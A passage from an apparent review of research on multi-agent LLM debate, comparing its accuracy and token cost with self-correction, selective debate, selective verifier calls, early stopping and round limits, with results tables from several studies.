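*The Cost of Consensus*, published in May 2026, compares debate with two controls. In all three, ten copies of a small model answered a question and revised their answers twice, and then a vote decided the result. In the debate, each copy read the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In the self-correction control, each saw only its own previous answer. In the noise control, each read reasoning about unrelated problems.

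The table gives accuracy on hard arithmetic problems and hard MMLU questions, and the average number of tokens per problem.

| Test and model | Debate | Self-correction | Noise | Debate tokens | Self-correction tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| Arithmetic, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
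| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| MMLU, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Self-correction was more accurate than debate in every row, although debate used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The unequal budgets favored debate, so the comparison still counts against it. Reading about unrelated problems also beat debate in five of the six rows, so the peers' arguments apparently contributed little.

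The Llama differences are small enough to be due to chance. Ministral's drop to 20.7% may be due more to the 350-token limit on arithmetic replies than to the debate. Reading peers' answers made its replies longer, and the same limit had made most of its MMLU replies unreadable until the researchers raised it.

Nearly all the extra tokens came from reading. In the Qwen arithmetic debates, the copies wrote only 4% more than under self-correction but read 12,752 more tokens. The formula gives 10 × 9 × 2 = 180 messages read, so each message averaged about 71 tokens. Providers usually charge less for reading than for writing. If a token read cost a quarter as much as a token written, this debate would cost about 2.1 times as much as self-correction instead of 3.4 times.

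Neither Tran and Kiela nor *The Cost of Consensus* tested an evidence requirement or an acceptance gate, so their results don't show what either rule would add. They do show how much computation the exchange between models uses, which a debate with these rules would also need, and they provide a single-model baseline that uses less. A fair test would give the single model the same verifier as the debate. For example, a gate that runs a program's tests can check an answer from one model as easily as an answer from ten. If most of the benefit comes from the verifier, a developer can use it with a single model instead of a debate.

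### Starting a debate only when it may help

Debate does not improve the answers to most questions, because the first answer is already right or the debate would not correct it. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) describes a system that tries to predict which questions are worth debating. One model answers, argues for an alternative, and states its confidence in each. A program extracts 41 features from the text, such as hedging words and sentence complexity, and a small classifier uses them to decide whether to start a debate. Fan and colleagues trained the classifier on two datasets that they did not use for testing.

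The table gives accuracy using Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the average number of tokens per question in brackets. MedQA contains medical exam questions, GSM8K grade-school math problems, and ScienceQA school science questions with images.

| Test | One answer | iMAD | Debate every question | Vote among five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 76.6% (653) | 82.0% (1,300) | 81.9% (4,034) | 77.3% (3,482) |
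| MMLU | 86.8% (764) | 89.2% (1,010) | 89.5% (3,348) | 88.2% (3,772) |
| GSM8K | 71.3% (618) | 84.8% (1,025) | 76.4% (3,446) | 74.5% (3,622) |
| ScienceQA | 86.0% (1,720) | 90.8% (2,893) | 89.4% (6,777) | 86.2% (9,833) |

On MedQA, iMAD matched the accuracy of full debate with about a third of the tokens. Debating every question corrected 11.9% of the answers and made 6.6% wrong that had been right, a net gain of 5.3 points. iMAD debated only 13.5% of the questions, correcting 7.1% of all answers and making 1.7% wrong, a net gain of 5.4 points. The debates it skipped would have corrected about as many answers as they made wrong.

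The large gain on GSM8K is less convincing. A single answer from Gemini was right only 71.3% of the time, while the older ChatGPT model in Du and colleagues' 2023 experiments reached 81% with a simple vote. The setup may have lowered Gemini's accuracy, perhaps by limiting each reply to 512 tokens. If so, avoiding harmful debates would matter less in a normal setup.

A model's stated confidence is a weaker guide to whether a debate is worth starting. An earlier system called DOWN starts a debate only when confidence falls below a threshold, and reached 79.2% on MedQA with 1,161 tokens. Fan and colleagues found that wrong answers often came with high confidence. Their own classifier also has trouble with fluent mistakes, and on MMLU it missed slightly more than half of the useful debates. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* reports debate-level accuracy with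 close to the number of tokens one model uses, because a leader brings in other models only in some cases.

### Calling the verifier only when it can change the result

A system can save on verifier calls in the same way. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), a verifier's verdict replaces one of seven votes on a piece of code, as in Shu's experiment. The replacement can change the result only when the panel is split four to three, so the system can skip the verifier in all other cases.

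| Method | Verifier calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Panel alone | 0% | 82.44% |
| Verifier on every case | 100% | 84.26% |
| Verifier only on four-to-three splits | 16.2% | 84.26% |
| Verifier on a random selection of cases | 16.2% | 82.74% |
| Verifier's verdict alone | 100% | 87.60% |

The selective rule kept all the benefit of the replaced vote with less than a sixth of the calls. But the verifier alone was more accurate than any combination with the panel, and it needed little computing. A developer with a verifier like this one would do better to follow its verdict and ignore the vote. The selective rule makes more sense for an expensive verifier, such as a human expert.

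The selective rule also works only if the panel still disagrees, so the verifier has to run before the debate. Shortening the debate would not help much, because Shu found that the second and third rounds accounted for only 7% of the lost disagreement.

### Stopping when the evidence no longer changes

A debate that has started can still end early. VerifyAgent, a system that Eze (2026), in *Beyond Self-Critique*, tested on 40 research hypotheses, decides when to stop from changes in a list of claims. The list marks each claim as supported, contested, refuted or unknown, and every supported claim must come with a quotation from a paper's abstract. One agent argues for the claims, another challenges them, and a third updates the list. After each round, the system calculates

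change = claims with a new status or clearly different confidence / claims in the longer list

The debate stops when the share of claims that change is below 0.10. With 20 claims, it ends if one changes (0.05) but continues if three change (0.15).

VerifyAgent used an average of 8.28 model calls per hypothesis, while a version set to run three rounds used 19.52, about 2.4 times as many. However, the stopping rule had little chance to respond to evidence in this test, because the system asks the researcher for clarification after each round and was always told that there was no further context. In 36 of the 40 runs, nothing on the list then changed and the system stopped after one round. A version fixed at one round used 8.00 calls, so nearly all the saving came from running one round instead of three.

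In 77.5% of the runs, more than 30% of the claims were still unresolved when VerifyAgent stopped. With three fixed rounds, this was true of 85.0% of the runs, so longer debates did not resolve more. Eze did not score the verdicts against known answers, so the experiment cannot show whether stopping early reduces accuracy.

The measure can also miss real changes. It matches claims by exact wording and does not count new, deleted or reworded claims as changes. A round that rewrote the whole list would score zero and end the debate. Comparing the claims by meaning would avoid this, but it would require another model.

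### Limiting the rounds

The simplest way to reduce computation is to set a low limit on the number of debate rounds. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured how such a limit affects judgments of chatbot safety. A critic argued that a chatbot's response to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around its safeguards) was unsafe, a defender disputed this, and a judge decided whether the chatbot had given harmful help. Qwen3-14B played all three roles.

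The researchers compared the verdicts with human labels on 11,100 responses. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The costs are based on mid-2025 prices.

| Maximum rounds | Agreement (kappa) | Cost per 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | $1.24 |
| 1 | 0.696 | $2.87 |
| 2 | 0.714 | $3.60 |
| 3 | 0.733 | $4.13 |
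| 4 | 0.726 | $4.36 |
| 5 | 0.722 | $4.66 |

The first round produced 77% of the improvement that three rounds gave over no debate, using 56% of the extra computation. After the third round, agreement fell slightly, possibly by chance, while computation kept rising. There is no sign that a fourth or fifth round helps. Later rounds added little computation because the debate stopped early if the critic and defender agreed on the level of risk or began to repeat themselves.

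With three rounds of debate, the small model came close to GPT-4o, which reached a kappa of 0.759 without debate at $9.03 per 10,000 responses. Lin and colleagues did not test having Qwen3-14B judge each response several times for the same cost as a debate, so some of the first round's gain may come from the extra computation.

Later rounds also added little in other experiments. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, the accuracy of ten mixed teams rose from 84.6% with one round to 87.2% with two, then stayed flat up to five. Elasky and colleagues found no measurable benefit from rebuttals in the pairings where an opening critique helped the judge.

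Debaters can also save computation by reading fewer peers. When each of ten debaters reads two others instead of nine, the reading falls by 78%. In *The Cost of Consensus*, this did little to stop Qwen debaters from adopting the most common peer answer. On arithmetic, they did so 69.4% of the time after reading two peers and 73.4% after reading nine. With either number of peers, debate was never more accurate than self-correction.
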